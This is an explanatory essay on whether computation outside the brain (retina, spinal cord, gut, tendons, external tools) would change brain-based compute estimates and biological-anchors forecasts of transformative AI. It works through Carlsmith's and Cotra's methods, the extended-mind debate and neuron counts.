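# Computation outside the brain and brain-based forecasts of AI

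## How brain-based compute estimates feed forecasts of AI

Some forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are based on the human brain. The forecaster estimates how much computation a brain performs, how much it would take to train a machine of similar ability, and when somebody will be able to afford that. The roboticist Hans Moravec in 1998 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2005 published early versions, which mostly compared estimates of the brain's computation with trends in computer hardware. Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, later took the idea much further. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimated the brain's computation. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) used an estimate of that kind to forecast dates for transformative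 AI (TAI).

But the brain relies on the rest of the body. The retina processes images before sending signals to the brain, and the eyes move to pick out useful information. The spinal cord and gut have their own nerve circuits, and springy tendons help steady a runner's stride. If part of human thinking happens outside the brain, a forecast based on the brain alone underestimates the computation needed and predicts too early a date. How far off the date is depends on how much computation was left out, whether an AI would need it, and how the forecast uses the brain estimate.

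### Operations, neurons and synapses

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer. FLOP/s is the number of these that a machine performs each second. The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, and each extra zero is one order of magnitude, a factor of ten. A V100 graphics processor cost around $10,000 in 2020 and ran at about 1e14 FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost roughly $1 billion and reached about 4e17 FLOP/s.

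Run-time compute is the FLOP/s that a finished AI system needs to operate. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the system, mostly by running it repeatedly on examples and adjusting it after each batch. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. A computer that could run a brain-sized AI might therefore fall far short of what is needed to train one, which is the main reason the older forecasts from hardware alone were too simple.

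The brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that send and receive electrical and chemical signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that slightly raise or lower the next cell's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight, and much of what they call learning consists of changes in these weights.

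Real neurons also do things this sketch leaves out. They release chemicals that diffuse widely and alter whole groups of cells, and some exchange current directly through electrical junctions. Non-neuronal cells called glia may also take part in the processing.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that the human brain can. He consulted more than thirty experts and used four methods to estimate the number.

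He most trusts the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what the brain does. In its simplest form, the estimate is a multiplication.

**synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s**

Cotra, citing Carlsmith, puts the number of synapses at 1e14 to 1e15 and the average firing rate at roughly 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. The number of FLOP per spike is a modelling choice. One FLOP is enough if a spike only adds a synaptic weight to the next neuron's running total. Tracking the exact timing of inputs, or slow changes in the weight itself, takes more. Carlsmith's range for this method is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The lowest values, 1e14 synapses each receiving a spike every ten seconds at one FLOP per spike, give the bottom of that range. With the highest values, 1e15 synapses at two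 spikes per second, reaching the top takes about 50 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith finds the considerations for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones.

Carlsmith's functional method starts with a part of the nervous system whose job artificial systems can already approximate, either the visual cortex or the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. He gives these results less weight because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex is doing or how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain. He still takes the visual cortex results as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low.

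The limit method sets an upper bound on the brain's computation by combining the brain's energy budget with Landauer's principle, which gives a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely (under 10%) that matching the brain takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s. The last method, the communication method, is based on how much information the brain's parts can pass to one another. Carlsmith sketched it in the hope that others would pursue it, and did not vet the numbers.

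Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, though less might also be enough. Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes*, a shorter account of the same work, compares the problem to wondering whether you have enough bricks for a bridge when you know of only one bridge like it. The existing bridge can show that a certain number of bricks would be enough, but a cleverer design might use fewer. The estimate also assumes ample memory and fast connections between a computer's parts, and in practice either can run short before FLOP/s do.

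How much to trust the figure depends a good deal on where one puts the burden of proof. Some of Carlsmith's experts started with simple neuron models that have had some success, and wanted a reason to add detail. Others started with the full biophysics of the cell and wanted a reason to leave anything out. Existing evidence cannot settle this disagreement. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet by 2020 nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith adds that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. His range spans four orders of magnitude even without considering computation in the eyes or the spinal cord.

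### From a brain estimate to training compute

A figure in FLOP/s does not by itself give a date, so Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train what she called a transformative model. In the podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (AXRP, 2021), she described this as one trained model that, copied and used everywhere, would bring about a change like the Industrial Revolution. Her report first calculates the computation needed to train it with 2020 methods, then adjusts for better methods and cheaper chips.

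The core of the calculation is a formula:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

*F* is run-time compute, in FLOP per "subjective second". Epoch AI, a research organisation that published a guide to the report in 2022, explains a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words of text. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s. She set *F* ten times higher, at around 1e16, because she thought the AI designs of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than brains.

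*P* is the number of parameters, the values in a neural network that training adjusts. Cotra derived it from *F*. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she expected a transformative model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Dividing 1e16 by the product of those two ranges gives 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

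The term *K* × *P*^α is the number of pieces of experience that the model must learn from. Cotra put the exponent α at about 0.8, so larger models need more pieces, but slightly fewer than in proportion to their size. The effective horizon length, *H*, is the length of each piece, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

Cotra applied the formula to a small example, a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds), a model about a tenth the size of a mouse brain at 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, about 3e9 parameters, and a *K* of 1,700. The data term is then roughly 6.5e10 hour-long pieces of experience. Multiplying it by the horizon and the FLOP per subjective second gives about 2e25 FLOP, which would cost about $200 million at her optimistic price of 1e17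 FLOP per dollar.

The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model trained to predict the next word gets feedback on each prediction immediately, so its horizon can be around a second. But she thought a transformative model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. In evolution, feedback on which animals were better learners took a generation, so the horizon for such a model could be years. Against this, she noted that people can reward a model for promising steps without waiting for the outcome, that long tasks often break into short ones, and that skills learned on short problems may carry over to longer ones. She considered any horizon from one second to 1e9 seconds (about 32 years) possible.

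### The six anchors

Cotra used six compute anchors, biological quantities that might indicate how much computation it would take to train a very capable AI, and gave each one a probability.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to about age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain FLOP/s, with horizons up to about 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
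| Genome | Brain FLOP/s, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain FLOP/s, with horizons up to about 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain FLOP/s, with horizons up to about 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that even the evolution anchor is too low. The top and bottom of the table differ by thirteen orders of magnitude.

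The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. Cotra supposed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from an infant to peak productivity. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds performs 1e24 FLOP. That is only about ten times the 1e23 FLOP that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, had used in 2019, at a cost of around $1 million.

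Cotra thought 1e24 would not be enough, so she multiplied it by about a thousand to get 1e27, though she called the factor somewhat arbitrary. One of her reasons was that AI systems learn far more slowly than children. The language model GPT-3 had trained on text that would take a person around a hundred lifetimes to read. Evolution may also give babies a head start, such as a feel for faces or solid objects. She then lowered the probability of any budget close to what companies could already afford, because somebody would probably have built a transformative model by then if that much compute were enough. This moved the median up to 1e28.

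If the brain figure missed some computation, correcting it would change the anchors by different amounts. Suppose the true figure were ten times higher. The lifetime anchor would rise tenfold, as would the genome anchor, whose parameter count comes from DNA. The three neural network anchors would rise by more, because a higher *F* also means a higher *P*, and a larger model needs more data. The formula gives 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63 times as much training compute. Cotra's rule of thumb is about a hundredfold increase in training compute for each tenfold increase in run-time compute. The evolution anchor would hardly change, since Cotra based it on the nervous systems of tiny worms.

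Small omissions matter much less. If the brain figure left out computation equal to a tenth of its value, including it would raise the neural network anchors by about 19%, which is small compared with a range that already spans four orders of magnitude. An omission would change the forecast noticeably only if the missing part of the body did work comparable with the brain's, or work that would take an unusual amount of computation to replace.

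### When somebody could pay for it

The last step is to compare the computation needed for training with what a developer could afford each year. Epoch AI describes three trends that close the gap between them in Cotra's forecast. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that after 2025 the largest training budget would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Forecasters often combine these trends into effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

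For each year, the model then gives the probability that the affordable amount of compute exceeds the required amount. Epoch AI reports probabilities of 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than the method has.

These are dates at which a training run becomes affordable. Treating them as dates for transformative AI assumes that computation is the bottleneck. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a guide to the report for general readers, Holden Karnofsky explains how this assumption could make the forecast too early or too late. Developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give a model huge numbers of tries at the task that matters, which may turn out to be prohibitively hard. On the other hand, somebody may find a much cheaper route than brute-force training. Karnofsky thought the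 forecast was more likely to be too late.

He was right about the direction. Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and in February 2026 Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, mainly because algorithms had improved much faster than she assumed. The largest error in the earlier 2052 median came from the growth rates rather than the estimate of the brain.

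## Deciding what a brain estimate leaves out

Anyone correcting a brain-compute estimate for computation elsewhere in the body first needs to know what the estimate covers. Carlsmith briefly notes that many tasks take more than a brain, since they may require something like a body or depend partly on information-processing outside the brain. For those tasks, he estimates only the FLOP/s that would replicate "the brain's role".

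### What Carlsmith counted

He explains the limit in endnote 82 of the Open Philanthropy report. He writes that he has not engaged in depth with the literature on embodiment, which deals with how thinking depends on the body and on acting in the world. At a glance, he finds four claims in it. The first is that brains are adapted to their particular bodies and surroundings. The second is that the body's shape can contribute to control, perception and computation, and that people store and process some information outside the head. The third is that the body helps to coordinate thought with action. The fourth is that nobody will build advanced AI until machines can learn by acting in complex environments in real time, perhaps with robot bodies. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested something like the last claim to him in conversation.

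Carlsmith thinks all of this may well be true, but he doesn't think it undermines his question, which is what would replicate the brain's contribution to a task, whether or not a body also contributes. He does "simply disagree" with the stronger claim that a machine without a body could never, even in principle, solve software problems, compete in mathematics competitions or review scientific papers.

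Carlsmith has good reason to leave out computation outside the brain for those tasks. His examples are writing code for a complex problem within an hour, reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, and solving a set of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. A person needs eyes to read the questions and hands to type the answers, but a computer can take in and return the text directly. GPT-3 had no body and could already write some code when Carlsmith published, and later models do it far better.

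Carlsmith does not define which tasks count as cognitive, except to exclude those that depend on the brain's biological material, such as serving as a three-pound weight. But he compares his category with a list by the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio that includes visual perception, hearing and control. People rely heavily on parts of the body outside the skull for these tasks.

The mechanistic estimate adds up three kinds of work in the brain: ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and other signals such as those that glia may send. The figure of about 1e11 neurons rests on a 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues, who found about 86 billion in the adult male brain. As Carlsmith understands it, the best method for such counts is to dissolve brain tissue into a soup and count the cell nuclei. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, 1e11 neurons give 1e14 to 1e15 synapses.

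The synapse count is uncertain even within the brain. Several of the studies Carlsmith cites cover only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and find about 1.5e14 synapses there. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head, and Carlsmith made no separate estimate of its synapses. The research group AI Impacts guesses that the whole brain has 1.3 to 2.3 times as many synapses as the cerebral cortex alone. That would still put the whole-brain count in the lower half of Carlsmith's range.

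None of these numbers include the retina, the spinal cord, the nerve cells of the gut, tendons or pocket calculators. Carlsmith's functional method uses the retina, but only as a basis for estimating the brain's computation.

### Four kinds of outside help

People use the phrase "cognition outside the brain" for at least four things, and a forecaster has to measure each of them differently.

Nerve tissue outside the brain is the easiest to account for. The retina, spinal cord and gut contain neurons that signal much as the brain's do, so a forecaster can count them and multiply synapses, spikes and FLOP per spike in the same way.

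Actions that gather or simplify information are harder to account for, because their benefit does not come from a countable piece of tissue. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes research by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio on Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make thinking easier. Moving the eyes to get a better look has a similar purpose.

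The mechanics of the body can also reduce the brain's work. A springy tendon starts to absorb a bump before a signal could travel to the brain and back. Engineers have also built passive walkers, machines that walk down a slope with no motor or controller.

Then there are tools and surroundings. Clark and Chalmers mention pen and paper for long multiplication, the letter tiles that Scrabble players shuffle to find words, and navigators' slide rules. They also include language, since a philosopher may develop her ideas by writing them down.

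Some cases belong to more than one group. A fish flaps its tail to create eddies and then draws energy from them, so it is acting, using its body and exploiting the water. The brain moves the eyes by sending commands to muscles outside it, which changes the image on the retina. A forecaster who adds a separate figure for each part involved may count the same work several times.

### Does outside help count as thinking?

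Clark and Chalmers argue that it sometimes does. They put their names in order of how strongly each believed the thesis.

Clark and Chalmers start with three Tetris players. One rotates the shapes mentally. Another can press a button to rotate them on the screen. The third, in the future, has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Using the implant seems to be thinking just as much as mental rotation is. But the button does the same job as the implant, and the only obvious difference is that the button is outside the skull. Clark and Chalmers say this difference can't settle whether using the button is thinking, because whether the skull matters is the question in dispute. They conclude that a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking outside it. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

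Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. In the foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*, Chalmers makes the same claim about his iPhone.

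One objection is that real thinking has to be portable, and a person can lose a notebook but takes the brain everywhere. Clark and Chalmers accept that the brain, perhaps together with the body, is a basic package worth studying in its own right. But they think what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when somebody needs it. Brains also fail at times, as in sleep or drunkenness, and an engineer might always carry a slide rule.

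Brie Gertler, another philosopher, separates the claim that processing can happen outside the brain from what she considers the more contentious claim that beliefs can be there. Only the claim about processing is very relevant to FLOP/s, because a belief written in a notebook takes up storage but involves no processing between readings.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the whole idea in "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", a chapter in Menary's edited collection *The Extended Mind* (2010). They mainly object that Clark and Chalmers infer that something is part of thinking because it helps to cause thinking. This inference fails because thought stops within seconds without a heartbeat, yet hardly anyone would call a heartbeat part of thinking.

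Clark and Chalmers can answer that a heartbeat fails their own test, because pumping blood would not count as thinking even if it happened in the head. The question is then what makes any process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa think that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while marks on paper mean something only because people agree on how to read them. Clark and Chalmers think it is enough for the notebook to guide Otto's behaviour as memory guides Inga's. The two sides define thinking differently, and it is hard to see what experiment could decide between them.

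The philosopher Robert Rupert offers a more cautious alternative, which he calls embedded cognition, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). He agrees that thinking depends on the outside world far more than people used to suppose. In his example, a man wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. The man could keep a detailed mental picture of everything in the room and search it for a match with his memory of her, but glancing around for signs of life takes far less work. His brain computes less because the room is simple, but Rupert sees no reason to call the room part of the man's mind.

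Rupert argues that the leap from embedded to extended cognition mistakes what helps explain thinking for a part of thinking. He compares this to a mistake about history. Nobody can fully understand the German invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. If everything relevant to thinking counted as part of it, researchers would face a huge number of short-lived systems, one for each combination of person and object. He argues that when the embedded account explains the evidence equally well, researchers should prefer it because it changes less of what they already accept.

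I find Rupert's the more useful description for a forecaster, but little depends on the choice.

Both sides accept that Otto's brain stores less because he keeps information in his notebook, and that the man in the room needs only a glance. They disagree about where to draw the boundary of the mind, but moving that boundary does not add or remove any operations.

### When does a physical system compute?

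A forecaster who tries to avoid arguments about the mind by asking only which parts of the body compute faces a similar problem. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (2002) argues that observers read computation into physical objects, and that by a loose enough standard even a wall could count as running a program. In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, Maley (2022) takes seriously the view that brains compute, since people can build computers out of almost anything. But he warns that without empirical criteria, computation "remains a matter of perspective", especially in things that nobody designed as computers.

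The essay *Pondering computation in the real world* illustrates the difficulty with an electrical device that adds two binary digits and shows the result on a red and a green light. Entering 1 and 1 turns on only the red light. If red stands for two and green for one, the result is 2, which is correct. If somebody swaps the labels, the device physically behaves exactly as before, but the result is now 1. Whether the device adds therefore depends on how somebody reads the lights as well as on its physics.

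Philosophers and physicists have proposed stricter standards. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, treats computing as a kind of modelling. Horsman, Stepney, Wagner and Kendon proposed a practical test in *When Does a Physical System Compute?* (2014). Someone or something must encode a problem in the system's physical state, let the system change, and decode the answer, relying on a well-tested theory of how the system behaves. A slide rule passes the test because a user can multiply 2 by 3 by setting lengths proportional to their logarithms end to end and reading off 6. A tendon in a runner's leg normally fails the test because nobody encodes a problem in it. The retina is harder to judge because the only user of its output is the brain.

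Without some such limit, an estimate would have to count everything. Joel Parthemore discusses a version of this worry that philosophers call cognitive bloat, in which the mind expands to include whatever a person happens to use. The computational version is worse, because a computer can simulate almost any physical process if it uses an enormous amount of computation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating the random behaviour of single molecules in a brain would take about 1e43 FLOP/s, which is 28 orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's central figure. By the same reasoning, a glass of water would count as a supercomputer, because simulating its molecules would also take an enormous amount of computation. The computation needed to simulate a body part is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI would need in its place.

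### Replacement cost

A forecaster can leave both disputes open by asking how much extra computation an AI would need to do a task without the body part, after using any cheap substitute available. This amount is the part's replacement compute.

**replacement cost = computation without the part, using the best cheap substitute − computation with the part**

The compute an AI needs to replace a computation done outside the brain depends on the task, and it can differ hugely from what a brain would need. Carlsmith points out that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in the head takes a great many spikes, though a computer does it in one FLOP. Similarly, if a brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s and a Tetris player used a hundredth of it for a full second to rotate a shape mentally, that would take 1e13 FLOP. A program stores the shape as the positions of four squares and rotates it by swapping each pair of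 coordinates and changing one sign. The game's rotate button saves the player most of a second of thought, but an AI needs almost no compute to replace it.

Replacing Otto's notebook also takes practically no computation, whether or not the notebook was part of his mind. Suppose it has 200 pages with 2,000 characters on each. As a computer file it would take up 400,000 bytes, and even a crude search that checked every character once would take about 400,000 simple operations. A machine capable of 1e15 operations a second would finish in less than a billionth of a second. The file does require memory, but Carlsmith's estimate already assumes that there is plenty.

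A camera is the obvious substitute for an eye. It captures the light, but a retina also processes the image before passing it on, and an AI may have to do some of that processing itself. Carlsmith's figures for image classifiers give a rough idea of how much computation this takes. EfficientNet-B2, a network that names the main object in a picture, starts from about 150,000 raw input values and uses about 1e9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise roughly ten images a second, and at that rate the network needs 1e10 FLOP/s. This is a hundred-thousandth of the central brain estimate, and it covers all the processing from pixels to label, including any that a retina would otherwise have done.

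Recognising objects is only a small part of vision, and the network makes mistakes that people would not. Carlsmith therefore considers increasing its computation up to a thousandfold to reach human level, though he says he more or less made up the last factor of ten. The full thousandfold increase would bring the network to 1e13 FLOP/s, or 1% of the brain estimate. He also cites a network that finds and labels several objects in one image, which would need about 3e12 FLOP/s at ten images a second. Copying the retina's exact nerve signals might take much more computation, but an AI with a camera doesn't need them.

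A leg spring shows how easily one can confuse computation with other costs. Suppose a robot has a motor at the knee instead of a springy tendon. A simple control program can make the motor imitate a spring:

**turning force = stiffness × (resting angle − current angle) − damping × speed**

That takes two multiplications and two subtractions, or 4 FLOP. If the program repeats the calculation a thousand times a second, it needs 4,000 FLOP/s, about four trillionths of the central brain estimate. Real robots need more, because motors respond late, sensors make errors, and a program may have to predict how the whole body will move. But the designer could instead fit a steel spring, which requires no computation.

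The motor may still require more of other resources, such as energy. Clark (2008) compares people with Asimo, a walking robot that precisely controls the angle of each joint. Asimo's cost of transport, the energy it uses to move a given weight a given distance, is about 3.2, compared with about 0.2 for a person. Clark attributes this sixteenfold difference to people's use of the natural swing and spring of their bodies. The comparison covers only energy, so it doesn't show that a robot needs sixteen times as much computation.

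### When an omission changes the estimate

An estimate that leaves out a body part is too low if the task needs what that part does and the AI has to do a substantial amount of computation to replace it. This might be true for a household robot that has to interpret touch from thousands of sensors, if the nerves and spinal cord do much of that work in people. Leaving out the nerves and spinal cord would not matter for a program that reviews papers. The estimate can also leave out help from the surroundings that the AI can use as well as a person can. If a tidy room makes it easier for a person to find something, it can make it easier for a robot too.

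The effect on training compute also depends on whether developers have to train the replacement. In Cotra's formula, 10% more run-time compute raises training compute by about 19% only if the addition is part of the trained model. A ready-made control program has no parameters to train, so if it accounted for the extra 10% and ran throughout training, it would raise training compute by only 10%.

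The opposite error is to count the same computation twice. Adding a separate figure for the retina to Carlsmith's visual cortex estimates would do this, because they scale up from an image classifier that works from raw pixels, and its FLOP already include any retina-like processing it needs. The figure could be added to the mechanistic estimate without double counting, since that estimate counts only synapses in the brain. It could also be added to the estimates that scale up from the retina by a factor of a thousand to a million, but it would increase them by at most 0.1%.

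Double counting can also happen between parts of the body. A tendon and a reflex in the spinal cord may both help to steady a leg, and a single control program might replace both. Adding up the neurons in the reflex, the computation needed to imitate the tendon and the computation needed to run the program would make the correction too large. Adding computation for eye movements carries a similar risk, because the brain cells that command them are already among the 1e11 neurons.

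Forecasters also shouldn't add together the computation for tasks that an AI does at different times. Carlsmith makes this point about people. If Einstein's physics takes one amount of computation and Toni Morrison's novels take another, a computer that can do either needs only the larger amount. Likewise, the computation needed to replace an eye and a leg adds up for a task such as catching a ball on the run, but not for proving a theorem, which requires neither.

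For an AI without a body, the brain estimate may be too high, since some of the brain's 1e11 neurons control breathing, posture and movement. Subtracting them would be difficult. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which researchers showed pictures to mice that were free to move, and found that the same neurons in the visual cortex responded to both the pictures and the animals' own movements.

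## Counting nerve cells outside the brain

A person has roughly 380 million neurons outside the brain and eyes, compared with about 86 billion in the brain. Nearly all of those 380 million are in the spinal cord and the wall of the gut. If each does about as much computation as a brain neuron, an estimate of brain compute that omits them is about 0.4% too low.

### The counts

The brain figure is uncertain by far more than 380 million. It comes from Azevedo and colleagues, who used a method called the isotropic fractionator. They dissolved brain tissue and counted the loose nuclei, using a stain to identify those from neurons.

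Azevedo's team had only four brains, all from men. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculates that they contained about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion neurons. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the male average runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other count he found used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and averaged 67 billion. Their brains were lighter, but the second lightest of the five had the most neurons, so weight doesn't obviously explain the gap. Lent, whose group made the second count, defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025) and stresses how hard it is to study human brains after death.

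A forecaster doesn't need to settle this. Goriely's interval for men is 26 billion neurons wide, nearly seventy times the number outside the brain and eyes. When Carlsmith rounded 86 billion up to 100 billion, he added about 14 billion neurons, more than thirty times the number in the spinal cord and gut.

*The Cellular Composition and Glia–Neuron Ratio in the Spinal Cord* (Bahney and von Bartheld, 2018) estimates that the spinal cord has 197 to 222 million neurons, about 13% of its cells. The estimates come from the fractionator and from stereology, in which researchers count cells in sample slices under a microscope and scale up.

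Michel and colleagues (2022) estimated in *How big is the little brain in the gut?* that the human gut has 168 million neurons. They stained samples from the whole digestive tract, measured the number of neurons per square centimetre, and scaled up using published dimensions of the human gut. The density varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 44% of the mean in the larger of the gut's two nerve networks. The review *Mycotoxins and the Enteric Nervous System* gives a higher figure of 200 to 500 million for mammals.

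The sensory ganglia are clusters of cells beside the spine that carry signals about touch, pain, temperature and muscle length to the spinal cord. *Human Dorsal Root Ganglia* (Haberberger, Barry and colleagues, 2019) cites a count of about 60,000 neurons in one neck ganglion and 100,000 in another. Across 31 pairs of spinal nerves, that suggests 4 to 6 million in total. This is probably a little high, because both ganglia serve the arm and many people lack the topmost pair.

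The heart has its own network of neurons, known as its "little brain." In *Morphology, distribution, and variability of the epicardiac neural ganglionated subplexuses*, Pauza, Skripka and colleagues (2000) stained 21 human hearts and estimated that an adult heart has 43,000 neurons, or one for every two million in the brain. *Gross and microscopic anatomy of the human intrinsic cardiac nervous system* gives an earlier estimate of more than 14,000.

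| Part | Neurons | Counting method | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 86 billion | Loose nuclei from four male brains | 73–99 billion for men; 61–73 billion in the study of women |
| Spinal cord | About 210 million | Loose nuclei and microscope slices | 197–222 million |
| Gut | 168 million | Density in stained samples, scaled up | Up to 500 million in older estimates |
| Sensory ganglia beside the spine | About 5 million | Two neck ganglia, scaled up | 4–6 million |
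| Heart | 43,000 | Neurons per ganglion × number of ganglia | 14,000 to 94,000, the top figure from young hearts |
| Both retinas | About 200 million light-sensing cells and 2 million output cells | Density maps of dissected retinas | 0.7–1.5 million output cells per eye |

The retina's row combines 100 million light-sensing cells per eye, from *Variability in Retinal Neuron Populations and Associated Variations in Mass Transport Systems* (Zouache, 2022), with the range of output cells from *Topography of ganglion cells in human retina*. It omits the cells in between. Most retinal cells signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, so a spike-based rule fits them badly and they need a separate estimate.

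Synapse counts are much scarcer than neuron counts. There seems to be none for a whole human spinal cord or gut, so any estimate has to be based on the brain's ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron.

### What the spinal cord and gut do without the brain

The spinal cord carries messages and also processes some signals itself. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the thigh muscle stretches and sends a signal to the cord, where motor neurons make the muscle contract without a signal from the brain.

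The cord can also produce more complicated movements. In 1980 Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman described experiments on frogs whose spinal cords they had cut off from the brain. When they put an irritant on a frog's foreleg, the hind leg reached over and wiped it away. If they moved the foreleg, the hind leg took a different path. The circuits in the cord were combining the location of the irritant with the position of the foreleg to aim the hind leg.

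Walking relies on the spinal cord too. In 1911 the physiologist Thomas Graham Brown cut the spinal cords of cats, along with the nerve roots that carry sensation from the hind legs. The muscles that bend and straighten the ankle still contracted in turn, as they do in walking. Neither the brain nor feedback from the legs could have set the rhythm, so the cord must have produced it. Graham Brown proposed that two groups of neurons alternate, with the active group inhibiting the other until the active group tires.

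Simulating that mechanism takes little computation. A program that used 20 FLOP to update a model of the two groups a thousand times a second would use 20,000 FLOP/s. A working robot needs much more than a rhythm, but an estimate based on the number of neurons in a circuit can greatly overstate the computation needed to replace it. People also depend on the brain for walking more than cats do, and a complete spinal cord injury usually leaves a person unable to walk unaided.

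*The Aging Enteric Nervous System* describes how the gut's neurons form two connected networks. One lies between the layers of muscle and drives movement, and the other lies beneath the inner lining and mainly controls secretion. In 1899 the physiologists William Bayliss and Ernest Starling cut the external nerves to a dog's small intestine and put a plug inside it. The intestine contracted behind the plug and relaxed in front of it, which pushed the plug along. Neurons in the intestinal wall detect the stretch and send opposite signals in the two directions. According to Davenport (2021), a writer at Michigan State University, intestines could perform many of their normal functions without any connection to the brain and spinal cord.

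These circuits work on their own, but independence doesn't make them large. Nor does an AI that writes code have any food to move.

### From neurons to FLOP/s

Carlsmith's mechanistic method can convert these counts into FLOP/s. For 380 million neurons, assuming 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and 1 to 50 FLOP per spike, it gives 4e10 to 4e14 FLOP/s, compared with 1e13 to 1e17 for the brain on the same assumptions. Scaling down Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 gives about 4e12 FLOP/s, or 0.4% of the brain's figure. A single V100 graphics processor could perform 25 times as many. Adding this to Cotra's formula would raise the training compute for the neural network anchors by about 0.7%.

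The assumptions might be too favourable to the brain, so it is worth trying harsher ones.

The neuron counts could be wrong. In *The human cell count and size distribution*, Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues (2023) surveyed cell counts throughout the body and found that studies of the same cell type often differ by a factor of two to four, and occasionally twenty. They consider the counts of neurons outside the brain and spinal cord especially uncertain. If the gut had twenty times as many neurons as Michel and colleagues found, it would have 3.4 billion, and the total outside the brain and eyes would rise to about 4% of the brain's.

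The comparison with the whole brain may also be misleading, because about 69 billion of its 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few incoming connections. The number of neurons outside the brain and eyes is 2.4% of the number in the cerebral cortex, which has 16 billion.

Firing rates could also be higher. Motor neurons often fire ten or more times a second while a muscle is contracting. If every neuron in the spinal cord, gut and ganglia fired ten times as often as the average brain neuron, all day, the share would be 4%.

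Denser connections could have a similar effect, since a large motor neuron can receive tens of thousands of synapses. But the spinal cord weighs only about 35 grams, roughly 2.5% of the brain's weight. If it had as many synapses per gram as the brain, it would have ten times as many per neuron as the rule implies. This is already a high estimate, because much of the cord consists of long fibres running up and down.

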